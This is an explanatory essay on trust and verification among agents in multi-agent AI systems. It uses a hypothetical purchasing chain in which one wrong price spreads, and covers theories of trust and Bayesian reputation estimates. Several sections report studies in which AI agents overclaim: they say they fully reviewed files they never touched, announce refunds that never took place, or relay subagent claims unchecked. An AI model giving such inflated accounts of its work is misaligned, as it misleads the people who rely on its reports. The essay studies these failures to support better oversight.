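# Trust and verification of outputs from multi-agent AI systems

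## Agents that build on one another's outputs

In a multi-agent AI system, some agents use the outputs of others as inputs. An agent is a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal, using tools (such as a web search, a database query or a payment service) or exchanging messages with other programs. Most agents today run on a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads what it has so far, chooses a tool, receives the result and chooses again until it finishes or meets a stopping rule.

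The meaning of "agent" varies. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* reserves the word for systems in which the model directs its own steps, and uses "workflow" where code fixes the order of steps beforehand. A wider usage of "agent" covers both. The difference matters a good deal to engineers, but less to anyone deciding whether to accept an output, because in a workflow, too, one model works from another's text.

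Developers divide a job among several agents partly because a model performs worse as its input grows. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that needs a client's order history while it diagnoses a technical fault. The history runs to more than 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A separate agent reads it and passes on 50 to 100 tokens, so the support agent can work on the fault without reading the full history. The other usual reasons are parallel work and specialised tools. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of its models beat a single model by 90.2% on a research test, though the test was the company's own and the team used about fifteen times the tokens of an ordinary chat.

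In the support case, the support agent sees a summary of the order history but never the history itself. If the summary leaves out a line that mattered, the agent cannot tell from what it has, and to find the omission it would have to load the full history, which the division of work is meant to avoid. Dividing the work is worthwhile partly because agents accept some outputs without examining them. If every agent rechecked everything, the system would lose much of the benefit of having several agents.

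A hypothetical company buys parts through four agents. A Reader extracts prices and terms from suppliers' contracts, a Researcher finds market prices, an Analyst recommends a supplier, and a Payer sends the money. Agents already do similar work at the health insurer Curative, where, according to Anthropic, a deal-making agent negotiates more than 2,000 provider contracts a week.

### Handoffs and arrangements

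A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Some developers use the term more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for people building on the company's models, a handoff transfers control. For example, a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent, which is then responsible for the reply. OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that the transfer is presented to the model as a tool, with a name such as `transfer_to_refund_agent`. When a manager agent calls a specialist but keeps responsibility for the answer, OpenAI describes the specialist as an agent used as a tool. Both arrangements are handoffs in the wider sense, because in each an agent continues from text it did not write. They differ in that, after a transfer of control, the agent that passed the customer on may never see the reply.

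The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which each agent works on the previous agent's output. A developer can put ordinary code, called a gate, between two steps to test the intermediate result before the next agent receives it.

Many working systems instead have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. In the research system Anthropic describes, a lead agent writes a plan, starts several subagents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to search further. It then passes everything to another agent that adds citations. The lead agent relies on the subagents' findings, and the subagents rely on the lead agent's instructions, which can also be faulty. When the lead agent gave a vague instruction about the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated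 each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Agents can also work as peers in discussion. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* contrasts subagents, which report only to the agent that started them, with teammates, which message one another directly and challenge one another's approaches. These teams still have a lead. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses "decentralized" only for systems with no overall controller. It also lists two other designs, a hierarchy with several levels of control and a shared pool of messages that all agents read from and write to.

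These shapes differ in which agents must decide whether to accept an output. In a chain, any later agent might notice a mistake, but each has only its predecessor's output to go by. An orchestrator can compare several workers' results, but it is also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that after several handoffs through an orchestrator, critical details are often lost or summarized away. Peers can contradict one another, though a mistake that one of them broadcasts reaches all the others at once. The four purchasing agents could be arranged in any of these shapes, but they are easiest to follow as a chain, from Reader to Researcher to Analyst to Payer.

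### Data, judgements, actions and reports

The outputs that agents pass to one another can be data, judgements or actions. The Reader's price is data about something that exists independently of the agent, so anyone with the contract can check it. The Analyst's recommendation is a judgement, and no document can settle whether a supplier is the best choice, though a reviewer can examine the reasons given and the underlying data. The Payer's transfer is an action that changes something in the world. The bank's records will show whether it took place, but checking them does not recover the money.

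An agent may also report on the work it did, as in "I read all twelve contracts in full," perhaps in the same message as twelve prices. Such reports are hard to verify because they describe activity that the receiving agent did not observe, and they come from the agent whose work is in question. The result may not help, since a table of twelve prices looks the same whether the Reader went through every schedule or stopped at the first page of each. Other agents and people also use these reports to decide whether to look any further. A wrong report of completeness can therefore do more harm than a single wrong price, because it can lead them to skip the check that would have found the error.

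*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting such failures, defines faithful reporting using two yes-or-no judgements about a task, each worth 1 for "completed" and 0 for "not completed". The first, φ_exec, is based on the record of what the agent did, and the second, φ_report, on what its final report conveys. The report is faithful when the two agree, so an honest admission of failure counts as faithful. It is unfaithful in the sense relevant here when φ_exec < φ_report, meaning that the work is incomplete but the report presents it as complete. The reverse occurs when an agent finishes the job but does not say so.

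*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents' reports overstate the work done. The researchers gave agents running on twelve current models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's capacity, and the instructions asked the agents to state how they had scoped the review. The researchers then used the logs to identify which files each agent had touched, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth or so it disclosed the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about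 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

A language model rather than a person sorted the claims into these classes, and file review is only one kind of work, so the percentages may not hold for a Reader of contracts. But the criterion for having touched a file was about as lenient as possible, so strict marking is unlikely to explain the result. Requiring agents to use subagents raised coverage, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. A false report can also pass beyond the first handoff. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

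Agents can also misreport their own actions. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs for cases in which the agent announced a refund or a changed booking that the final state of the database did not reflect. These false successes made up 45% of failed runs in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. Most runs succeeded, however, and the 616 false successes were about 6% of all runs. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the current state independently, false successes made up only 3% of failed runs. Advani is rightly cautious about the cause of this difference, since telecom was the only setting with such a check.

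Agents can also fail to report their progress. In one set-up that *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) tested, the system relied on progress markers that the agent wrote. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. The paper concludes that an agent's account of its own progress is useful evidence, but is unsafe as the sole authority wherever the system can read the same fact from its own records.

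### One wrong price

Suppose the company needs 10,000 pump seals and has draft contracts from two suppliers, Northgate and Harrow. Harrow charges €5.60 a seal. Northgate's price schedule lists €6.40 a seal for orders of up to 50,000 and €4.80 for larger orders. Harrow is cheaper for this order, at €56,000 against €64,000.

The Reader takes the wrong line from the contract. It records "Northgate, €4.80 per seal, payment on order" and adds that it has reviewed both contracts in full. The price is in the Northgate contract, but the Reader omits the condition attached to it.

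The Researcher receives that record and looks up the prices of comparable seals. It correctly finds that they sell for between €4.50 and €6.50, and notes that Northgate's offer is towards the lower end of that range. If it had found prices of €40 or 40 cents, the mismatch might have prompted a second look at the contract. Instead, its accurate research makes the wrong price look better supported.

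The Analyst now has two offers and a market range that includes both. It computes €48,000 for Northgate and €56,000 for Harrow. Northgate saves €8,000, so the Analyst recommends it, as it should given those inputs.

The Payer receives a supplier's name, an amount and a recommendation with reasons. Northgate is on the list of approved suppliers. The amount equals 10,000 times the recorded price and is within the €60,000 budget. The Payer sends €48,000. Some weeks later, Northgate bills the company for the other €16,000. This brings the purchase to €8,000 more than Harrow would have charged and €4,000 over budget.

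Only the Reader made a mistake in the ordinary sense. Each later agent's action was defensible given the information it had, and two of them checked the price against something else and found it consistent. Neither check could reveal the error, because the Payer's sum used the same wrong figure on both sides and the Researcher's range was wide enough to include both Northgate prices.

### The arithmetic of a chain

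Developers worry about chains of agents because small error rates add up. Suppose that each of the four agents is right 95% of the time, that their errors are independent (one agent's error doesn't change the chance of another's), and that any error spoils the result. The chain is then right 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time, so about 19 purchases in 100 go wrong.

If a check after each stage catches and repairs 80% of errors, the error rate of a stage falls from 5% to 1%, and the four-stage chain is right about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). Checks make a bigger difference in a longer chain. With twenty stages, they would raise the figure from 36% to 82%.

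Assuming that the agents fail independently hardly inflates the 81% figure. If the four agents always failed on the same five purchases in a hundred, the chain would be right 95% of the time, and if their failures never coincided, it would be right 80% of the time. Correlated errors do more harm when a checker shares the weaknesses of the agent it checks. A checker that runs on the same model as the Reader, and has trouble with the same price schedules, might catch 20% of errors instead of 80%. Each stage would then err 4% of the time, and the chain would be right about 85% of the time with all four checks, compared with 81% without them.

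If a developer tests the Analyst on clean data and finds it right 95% of the time, that figure doesn't show how the Analyst behaves when a price is false but plausible. Also, not every error spoils the result. A price that is off by a cent doesn't change any decision, and a later agent may catch an absurd one. The formula also treats all failures as equally serious, though a wrong recommendation that a buyer can still reject matters much less than a wrong payment. And it assumes that checks never reject good work and always test for the right thing. A check on whether €4.80 appears in Northgate's contract would have missed the error, because the figure does appear there. How far errors spread between agents in practice has to be measured and can't be worked out from a formula like this.

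In a few fields, a program can settle whether the finished work is right. Anthropic reports that when a team of agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the proof checker Lean checked it, and a separate comparison confirmed that the theorem stated was the intended one. Nobody had to take the agents' word for the result. The Payer has no such program to check the choice of a supplier. It could go back to the contracts and redo the work of the other three agents, which would leave little point in having them, or it could act on a name, an amount and an assurance that the Reader has reviewed everything. Usually it will have to do something closer to the second, so it needs grounds for acting on what it receives.

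## What it means to trust an agent

When the Payer sends €48,000 based on the work of the agents before it, we would ordinarily say it trusts them. But philosophers, economists and engineers mean quite different things by "trust". By some of their definitions the Payer trusts the Reader, by others only the company can trust it, and by at least one nobody can trust a program.

### Four accounts of trust

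The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust in 1988 as the probability that one party assigns to another doing a particular thing, when the first party must act before it can monitor the other, or without ever being able to. Calling someone trustworthy means judging that probability high enough to consider cooperating with them. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) describes this as the dominant tradition in economics and game theory, which was then spreading to artificial intelligence.

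How confident the Payer must be in the Reader's price depends on the Payer's other options. Choosing Northgate over Harrow saves €8,000 if the price is right and costs an extra €8,000 if it is wrong. If the Payer can't check, Northgate is the better choice whenever p, the probability that the price is right, is above 50%. But suppose the Payer can reread the contract for €40 and would be certain to find any mistake. Paying without rereading then has an expected loss of (1 − p) × €8,000, which is less than €40 only when p is above 99.5%. An estimate of 95% is therefore high enough to choose Northgate when checking is impossible, but not to skip a €40 check.

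Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, add that the trusting party must have something to lose. They define trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable" to what another does, because it expects the other to do something that matters to it, whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Trust therefore differs from cooperation, because an employee may work with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish any treachery. It also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees more willing to bring him bad news. Similarly, a Reader that always copied the lowest figure in a price schedule would be predictable, but the Payer should not pay on its figures.

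The company loses the money, and the Payer seems to have nothing to lose unless someone has given it a target that the loss would count against. Taken strictly, the account therefore makes the company the trusting party, which takes its risk through the Payer's acceptance of the price.

Mayer and colleagues also name three qualities that make a party worth trusting: ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability is specific to a domain, so a Reader might extract delivery dates very well and tiered prices badly. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable, and one sign of it is that a party's actions match its words. In this behavioural sense, a Reader that claims to have reviewed both contracts in full when it hasn't lacks integrity. Benevolence is harder to apply to software. The paper's example is a mentor who wants to help a protégé without being required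 to or rewarded for it, and it is not clear what the equivalent would be in a program that extracts prices.

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to Gambetta on other grounds. A bare probability, they argue, leaves out the reasons behind it, and so cannot explain why some information about a party bears on trust and other information doesn't. If trust were nothing more than a probability, they concede, the economist Oliver Williamson would be right to drop the word from the study of commerce. Their own account makes trust a set of beliefs, held relative to a goal, which support a decision to delegate. The trusting party believes that the other is competent, that it will actually do what is needed, and that relying on it is necessary or at least better than not relying on it. They express the degree of trust as a product:

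degree of trust = opportunity × ability × performance

The factors measure how strongly the trusting party believes that circumstances will allow the job, that the other party can do it, and that the other party will do it. The formula treats the three factors as independent.

Suppose the Payer is certain that each of two Readers will attempt the job. The first scores 0.96 for ability but 0.75 for opportunity, because its copy of the contract is a bad scan. The second scores 0.96 for opportunity because its copy is clean, but 0.75 for ability because it struggles with tiered prices. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.72 for both Readers. A better scan would help the first Reader and do almost nothing for the second, which needs a different model or an easier task.

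A defender of Gambetta can reply that causes matter to someone who wants to raise the probability, but that a Payer deciding today whether to pay faces the same odds with either Reader. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that the decision itself may differ, since people can react differently to a weak partner and to weak circumstances even when the overall risk is equal. That is plausible as psychology, but it gives a Payer no reason to do the same. Their better argument is that knowing the causes helps predict new cases. If the next contract arrives as a clean file, the first Reader's odds improve and the second's do not, and the Payer could not have predicted this from a single probability.

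The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. Someone whose shelf collapses has misjudged the shelf but has not been wronged by it. In her lectures *Trust*, Baier says that trusting someone includes believing in their goodwill as well as their competence. She adds that trust has a distinct feel, which people notice mainly when it is missing, for instance when they move from a friendly neighbourhood to a tense one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about what trust adds to reliance, and especially about what motive the trusted person must have.

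On Baier's account, the company would have a grievance against a clerk who signed that he had read both contracts when he hadn't. Its relationship to the Reader is more like that of the man to the shelf. If anyone has betrayed the company, it is a vendor who sold the Reader by promising that it reads every page.

### Accepting without checking

Of these writers, only Castelfranchi and Falcone considered artificial agents as well as people, and their account requires a set of beliefs about the other party. For a program that must act on a message it receives, it is more useful to define trust narrowly, as accepting an output without checking it on this occasion, because of an expectation about its source. The expectation comes from Gambetta and from Castelfranchi and Falcone. Accepting an unchecked output also creates exposure to loss, which may fall on the agent's owner, and this element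 comes from Mayer and colleagues. The definition leaves out goodwill, but even Baier, who wanted much more from trust, described it as a willingness not to control or monitor the trusted party.

This definition also treats trust as an act, whereas Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness that comes before taking the risk. The drawback is that the word no longer covers an agent's standing opinion of its partners. But an error passes from the Reader to the Payer when the Payer accepts the price, and a log can record that moment. The Payer's opinion of the Reader matters only once it affects what the Payer accepts.

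An agent may check one thing about an output and not another. The Payer multiplied the price by 10,000 and compared the result with the budget, so it checked the amount but trusted the price. In the definition, "because of" means that an agent with a lower opinion of the source would have checked or refused. The cost of checking can also matter. If a check costs €40, a Payer that pays without rereading when it is 99.8% confident, but rereads when it is 95% confident, is acting on its expectation in both cases.

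Whether the Payer can have an expectation is less obvious. Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. But the definition requires only a state that represents the source as reliable or unreliable and that changes what the agent accepts. This state could be a line in the agent's instructions, a note from earlier purchases or a habit from training.

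Language models can at least write about trust in these terms. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave several models a definition drawn from Castelfranchi and Falcone and had them assess five conversations between a fictional professor and a prospective doctoral student. When the student missed a second deadline without having asked for help, OpenAI's GPT-4o sensibly distinguished ability from willingness. It judged that the professor's trust in the student's competence had become fragile, but that both were still willing to improve matters. In the first conversation, though, it credited the professor with a request he had not made. A model that can describe trust also may not act on its description. For example, the Payer might describe the Reader's weaknesses well and still pay on the Reader's figures.

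Sometimes a person holds the expectation. If a developer tests the Reader, finds it good and connects it to a Payer whose instructions do not mention the Reader, the developer trusts the Reader, while the Payer only processes the input it receives.

### Neighbouring ideas

Reliance is broader than trust. An agent relies on something when its success depends on that thing, regardless of what the agent expects of it. For example, a Payer may have to settle an invoice within a minute, without being able to open the contract. It may then rely on the Reader's price even if it has good reason to doubt it. If the Payer would pay regardless of what it thought of the Reader, it is relying on the Reader without trusting it.

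Trustworthiness is a property of the source, whether or not anyone notices it. A Reader that gets 999 prices in 1,000 right is trustworthy about prices even if the Payer rereads every contract. Calibration is the match between how much an agent trusts a source and how reliable the source is. It can fail in both directions, and Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the harm from too little trust as well as too much. A party that is too wary misses good partners, collects more evidence than the decision justifies, and writes rules so detailed that they hinder someone who knows the job better.

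An agent accepts an output by default when it uses it unchecked and has no expectations of its source either way. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), the sociologist Niklas Luhmann drew a related distinction between confidence and trust. As Mayer and colleagues report his view, someone who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, never considering the alternative, is confident, while someone who sees that he might be let down and goes ahead anyway trusts. Default acceptance involves even less than confidence, because a confident person still has an expectation that events can disappoint. But Luhmann's distinction explains why an agent that never considered checking is a poor example of trust.

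Authentication establishes who sent a message. The Reader could sign its record with a cryptographic key, and the Payer could confirm that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the record since. But the €4.80 price in the record would still be wrong for an order of 10,000 seals. Identity matters to trust because an expectation has to be about a particular source, and without authentication an impostor could benefit from the Reader's good name. But authentication doesn't give the Payer a reason to expect good work from the Reader.

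### The trusted component

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure can break the system's guarantees. The term describes the system's dependence on the component, not anyone's opinion of it, so a component can be both trusted and known to be unreliable. Engineers regard such a component as a problem.

Suppose the company wants a guarantee that no single payment exceeds €60,000. If the Payer enforces the limit, the guarantee depends on the Payer, which can break it by misreading an amount or following a malicious instruction. If the bank's software refuses any transfer above €60,000, all four agents can fail without breaking the guarantee. The system then requires less trust, in the engineer's sense, and the company is safer. Engineers try to keep the trusted part of a system small because every component a guarantee depends on can break it and has to be examined.

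The bank's limit would not have helped with the pump seals, since €48,000 is well below it. A guarantee that the company always pays the contract price for the quantity ordered would depend on the Reader, or on whatever reread the contract in its place. It is better to need less trust where something simpler can take over the job, but nothing simpler exists for many of the judgements people give to language models.

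An engineer who wants to minimise trust and a manager who wants the agents to trust one another more may therefore have compatible aims. The engineer wants fewer components whose failure would matter, while the manager wants the agents to stop rechecking work that is nearly always right. A company can do both by having the bank enforce the limit and letting the Analyst accept the Researcher's figures.

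### Hard cases

An agent that never checks anyone and an agent with well-founded faith in all its partners would produce identical logs, with every output received and used. To tell them apart, one has to change what the agent knows about the source. For example, the Payer could be told that the Reader misread three of its last ten price schedules. If the Payer could check the contract but still pays without looking, it was accepting outputs by default. If it opens the contract, it was previously relying on an expectation about the Reader. Mayer and colleagues would describe a third possibility, a general propensity to trust that exists before there is any information about the particular party and, in its extreme form, amounts to blind trust. An agent whose instructions describe all its colleagues as reliable would have something like this. Its expectation is badly founded, but bad news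 about the Reader should be able to change it.

The reverse case is an agent that thinks highly of its partner but checks everything. Suppose company policy makes the Payer reread every contract, and in two years it has never found a mistake. For Gambetta, the Payer trusts the Reader, because it thinks the Reader is very likely to be right. Mayer and colleagues could agree, since the Payer might be willing to go without the check. On the narrower definition, the Payer does not trust the Reader with the price when it rereads the contract. That definition is useful because it separates a Payer that can catch the Reader's mistakes from one that will pass them on. It does depart from ordinary usage, since people say they trust colleagues whose work they check. The Payer's high opinion of the Reader can be described separately, by saying that it expects the Reader to be right.

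The same software output can require a different kind of trust depending on whether anyone checks it. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) considers a patch, a small change to a program that makes a failing test pass. In one case, a developer reads the patch before accepting it. The patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code, and the developer will notice if it doesn't. In the other, an agent commits the identical patch unread. Nobody will then notice a subtle fault until the program fails in use, so the severity of such a failure matters most. Consistency also matters, because the agent will make the next decision of this kind unsupervised too.

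The evidence one should demand surely depends on the arrangement as well as on the patch. But it is optimistic to assume that the developer will catch the fault. Glancing at forty patches in a morning gives little protection, and in many cases the developer would be trusting the agent while appearing to check it.

V and colleagues call the first arrangement assistive trust and the second delegated trust. They also distinguish process trust, in which agents revise something together over several rounds, from propagated trust, in which others build on an output after the exchange that produced it has ended. In their example, a doubtful assumption in a design document does little harm while two agents are still arguing over the document. Once a third agent writes code that depends on the assumption, later agents treat it as settled. They draw on Ken Thompson's 1984 point that anyone who runs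 a program also relies on the compiler that produced it.

The price of the pump seals propagated in this way. The Reader recorded it beside a contract that anyone could open. The Analyst then multiplied it and built a recommendation on it, which made the price a premise. Theories of trust between two parties do not easily describe this, and Mayer and colleagues expressly limit theirs to two specific parties. V and colleagues describe a developer who approves an agent's design once and never rereads it after another agent has turned it into code. By relying on the code, the developer continues to rely on the agent that wrote the design.

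This may be reliance rather than trust. If the Payer had received only the Analyst's recommendation, it might have had no information that a Reader existed, so it could hardly have had an expectation about it. It would have trusted the Analyst, perhaps on the assumption that the Analyst's inputs were sound, and relied on the Reader unknowingly. "Propagated reliance" would be a more accurate name, and it makes the danger clearer: an agent can end up depending on others in the chain that it has no reason to depend on.

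A smaller difficulty is that the four categories can overlap. V and colleagues derive them by asking how much control a human keeps and whether the output persists. Each category answers only one of these questions, so one case can fall under two categories. For example, a payment that an agent makes without review, using a price from an earlier agent, is both delegated and propagated. Yet their worked example gives each relationship a single label. Both labels matter for the Payer, because the combination of an old assumption and an unreviewed action causes the loss of money.

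V and colleagues are more helpful when they propose that an agent attach a short record to its output, listing the qualities it claims for the work, the evidence it has and what it could not verify. They note that existing protocols between agents can carry identity and reputation but have no field for this kind of evidence. For the pump seals, the record might have read "price copied from the schedule; minimum quantity not checked", and an Analyst could have acted on that. But this would have required the Reader to identify what it had missed. An agent that overlooks a condition will usually also leave it off the list of things it has not checked, and Smyth and colleagues' measurements of overclaiming suggest that agents are unlikely to report their gaps unprompted. V and colleagues present the whole framework as conceptual and make no empirical claim for it, so it is still unknown whether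 such records would improve anyone's decisions.

### The objection that AI can only be relied on

Mark Ryan argued in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that nobody can properly trust an AI system. Some theories of trust require the trusted party to have feelings or motives towards the person who trusts it, which Ryan argued AI lacks. Others require that the trusted party can be held responsible, and he argued that a program can't be. "Rational" theories define trust as well-founded expectations about performance. Ryan granted that AI meets this condition, but he called this reliance rather than trust. He also thought that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to treat software as a person and draws attention away from the people who build and use it.

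One reply, from Castelfranchi and Falcone, is that the trusted party does not need a mind, though the party who trusts must have beliefs and goals. People do speak of trusting a ladder or a map. Ryan could answer that people also call a car stubborn, and that ordinary usage does not show whether they mean it literally.

Mayer and colleagues apply their definition of trust to a party who "is perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". Many people perceive chatbots that way, so by this definition people can trust an AI system today. Ryan can accept this, since he objects that treating a program as if it had a will of its own is a mistake. The definition leaves open whether people are right to trust machines.

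A better reply is that "reliance" covers several cases that need to be distinguished. The company relies on the Reader whether the Payer acts on its price because the Reader has done well before, because the Payer would act on any price from anyone, or because the Payer has no choice. These cases need different remedies. The first may need only better evidence about the Reader, while the second needs a Payer that can take evidence into account. Someone who won't use "trust" for machines will need another word for the first case, but the argument about agents will stay the same, so to this extent the dispute is about a word.

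Ryan's point about responsibility concerns more than the word "trust", and it still holds. Saying "the Payer trusted the Reader" can seem to blame the Reader, which cannot repay €8,000. A person chose to let the Payer act on that price without a check. Defining trust as unchecked acceptance doesn't shift responsibility from that person to the software, though careless talk about agents trusting one another might.

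### What depends on the definition

Most questions about the purchasing system have the same answer on every account of trust. They are factual questions about outputs, such as how often the Reader gets a price right, whether a second Reader would make the same mistakes, and which errors a given check would catch. Followers of Baier and Gambetta could run the same tests and agree on the results.

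The definition of trust matters more when someone tries to measure it. An experimenter who counts unchecked outputs will mistake default acceptance for trust unless the experiment also varies what the agents know about one another. Estimating how likely a source is to be right gives Gambetta's quantity but doesn't show whether any agent acts on it. Anyone who asks whether a system should contain more or less trust also has to specify which kind, as the bank's limit showed.

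Baier's and Ryan's concerns matter mainly after a loss. If an agent cannot betray anyone, blaming it is pointless, and the company has to hold the vendor, the developer or its own staff responsible. Whether the threat of a bad reputation can keep an agent honest is partly a separate question, because it depends on whether the agent or its operator behaves differently when reputation is at risk. One can test that without deciding whether the agent has goodwill.

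On all these accounts, competence comes first for the Payer. Even Baier, who requires goodwill, also requires competence. When an agent has done the same work many times before, its record is the natural place to look for evidence of competence.

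## Trust estimated from an agent's record

A Payer that has checked a hundred of the Reader's prices and found two mistakes has some basis for estimating whether the next price will be correct. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have tried to turn such records into numbers that a program can act on. The calculation is easy to defend when the Payer did the checking itself and the checks were sound, but harder to defend when the record comes from strangers or when someone can substitute a different agent under the same name.

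### From a concept to a probability

*Formalising trust as a computational concept* (Marsh, 1994) defines trust precisely enough to implement in software. Each agent rates its general trust in another from −1, for complete distrust, to just under 1. It multiplies that rating by the usefulness and importance of the situation, and cooperates if the product exceeds a threshold that depends partly on the risk. Agents also differ in disposition. An optimist bases its trust on the best outcome it has seen, a pessimist on the worst, and a realist on something like the average.

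Marsh's trust values are hard to test because they are not probabilities. If the Payer's trust in the Reader is 0.6, no series of right or wrong prices could show that it should have been 0.7.

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) instead estimate how often an agent will perform well, which later events can confirm or contradict. This is close to Gambetta's idea of trust as a probability, with a rule for revising that probability.

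The rule follows from elementary statistics. Let p be the Reader's reliability, the share of its prices that are right in the long run. Before seeing any prices, the Payer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. For a given p, the probability of a particular sequence of s right prices and f wrong ones is pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. Because the prior is flat, Bayes' rule makes the Payer's revised distribution for p proportional to the same expression. Statisticians call it the beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Its average is the probability that the next price will be right (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

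expected reliability = ∫ p · pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ dp = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The result is the success rate with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added, so an agent with no record scores 0.5. Jøsang and Ismail's example has seven good outcomes and one bad one, which gives 8/10, or 0.8. This is the average value of p, although they call it the most likely value. The most likely value is the raw success rate, 7/8.

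Their system also accepts mixed outcomes. A half-satisfied customer can split one rating into half a success and half a failure. Ratings from large transactions can also count for more than ratings from small ones.

### How many checked outputs are enough

Suppose rereading a contract costs €100, so the Payer can save money by skipping it once the Reader's expected reliability passes 98.75%. If the Reader makes no mistakes, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(s + 2), and the expected error rate is 1/(s + 2). That rate equals 1.25% when s = 78, so the Payer needs 78 checked outputs with no errors.

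At that point it is still quite possible that the Reader falls short. After s checked outputs with no failures, the probability that the Reader's reliability p exceeds x is 1 − xˢ⁺¹. For x = 0.9875 and s = 78, this is only 63%. To be 95% sure that the reliability exceeds 98.75%, the company needs 238 checked outputs with no failures, the smallest s for which 0.9875ˢ⁺¹ is no more than 0.05.

For a single payment, the expected loss depends only on the average, so 78 would be enough for a buyer who doesn't mind risk. A company about to let thousands of payments through unchecked has more reason to ask for 238, because if the Reader is worse than it looks, the company will keep losing money from the same misjudgement.

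A single mistake raises the number of checked outputs needed for an expected reliability of 98.75% from 78 to 158, and each further mistake adds another 80. With records this short, the estimate depends on the starting assumption almost as much as on the evidence. The figures above assume a uniform prior, which treats a Reader that is right 10% of the time as no less plausible than one that is right 99% of the time. The Jeffreys prior, also conventional, adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, and cuts the requirement for a record without mistakes from 78 to 39.

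### When the check misses errors

So far, s has stood for the number of right prices. In practice it is the number of prices that passed a check. If the check catches a share d of the errors and never rejects good work, the recorded reliability tends towards

1 − d(1 − p)

If a Reader is right 95% of the time and a checker catches 80% of its errors, the Reader's recorded accuracy is 96%, a tolerable exaggeration. If the checker shares the Reader's weaknesses and catches only 20% of the errors, the recorded accuracy is 99%. That is comfortably above the company's threshold, even though the Reader makes four times as many mistakes as the threshold allows.

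Such a Reader would have about a 2% chance of passing all 78 checks if the checks were perfect, and a 46% chance with the weak checker. A longer record from the weak checker doesn't help, because further outputs only make the Payer surer of the wrong figure. If the check on the pump seals had been whether €4.80 appears somewhere in Northgate's contract, the output that cost the company €8,000 would have counted as a success.

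A developer who knows d can correct the recorded error rate by dividing it by d, which in the weak checker's case turns 1% back into 5%. But estimating d requires a set of errors that the developer already knows about from another source.

### Combining reports from several parties

A company that has just acquired its Reader has no record of the agent's work, but other companies may have used the same agent. If their reports are honest and don't count the same outcome twice, Jøsang and Ismail add them together. Thirty clean outputs at one company and 48 at another then count the same as 78 that the company observed itself.

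Ratings are often not fully candid. Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite a finding by Resnick and colleagues that ratings on eBay were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were also closely correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated.

Jøsang and Ismail therefore discount a report according to the reputation of the witness, the party that supplies it. If the witness has a record of R good and B bad outcomes, and reports s good and f bad outcomes for the Reader, the number of good outcomes that count is

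2Rs / ((B + 2)(s + f + 2) + 2R)

Suppose a witness reports 20 good outcomes and no bad ones. If the witness's own record is eight good outcomes and no bad ones, the 20 count as about five. If its record is three good and three bad, they count as one, and if it has no record, they count as nothing.

The weakness of their framework is that a witness's reputation comes from its own transactions, and an agent can do excellent work yet be a careless or dishonest judge of others. In TRAVOS, a model that Teacy, Patel and colleagues published in 2006, witnesses are rated by how their earlier reports turned out. A buyer starts with its own experience and consults witnesses only if that leaves too much uncertainty. For each witness, the buyer looks at how its own dealings went after similar reports from that witness, and uses these outcomes to estimate the probability that the current report is accurate.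 The lower that probability, the closer the buyer moves the report to the uniform prior.

Suppose a witness describes a Reader as more than 80% reliable. The buyer has acted on twenty such recommendations from this witness, and only ten of those deals went well. The probability that deals following such recommendations succeed more than 80% of the time is then about one in a thousand, so the new recommendation has almost no effect on the buyer's trust in the Reader. The method needs a history with each witness, which a new buyer lacks. A witness can also report accurately for a long time and then lie about one agent that matters.

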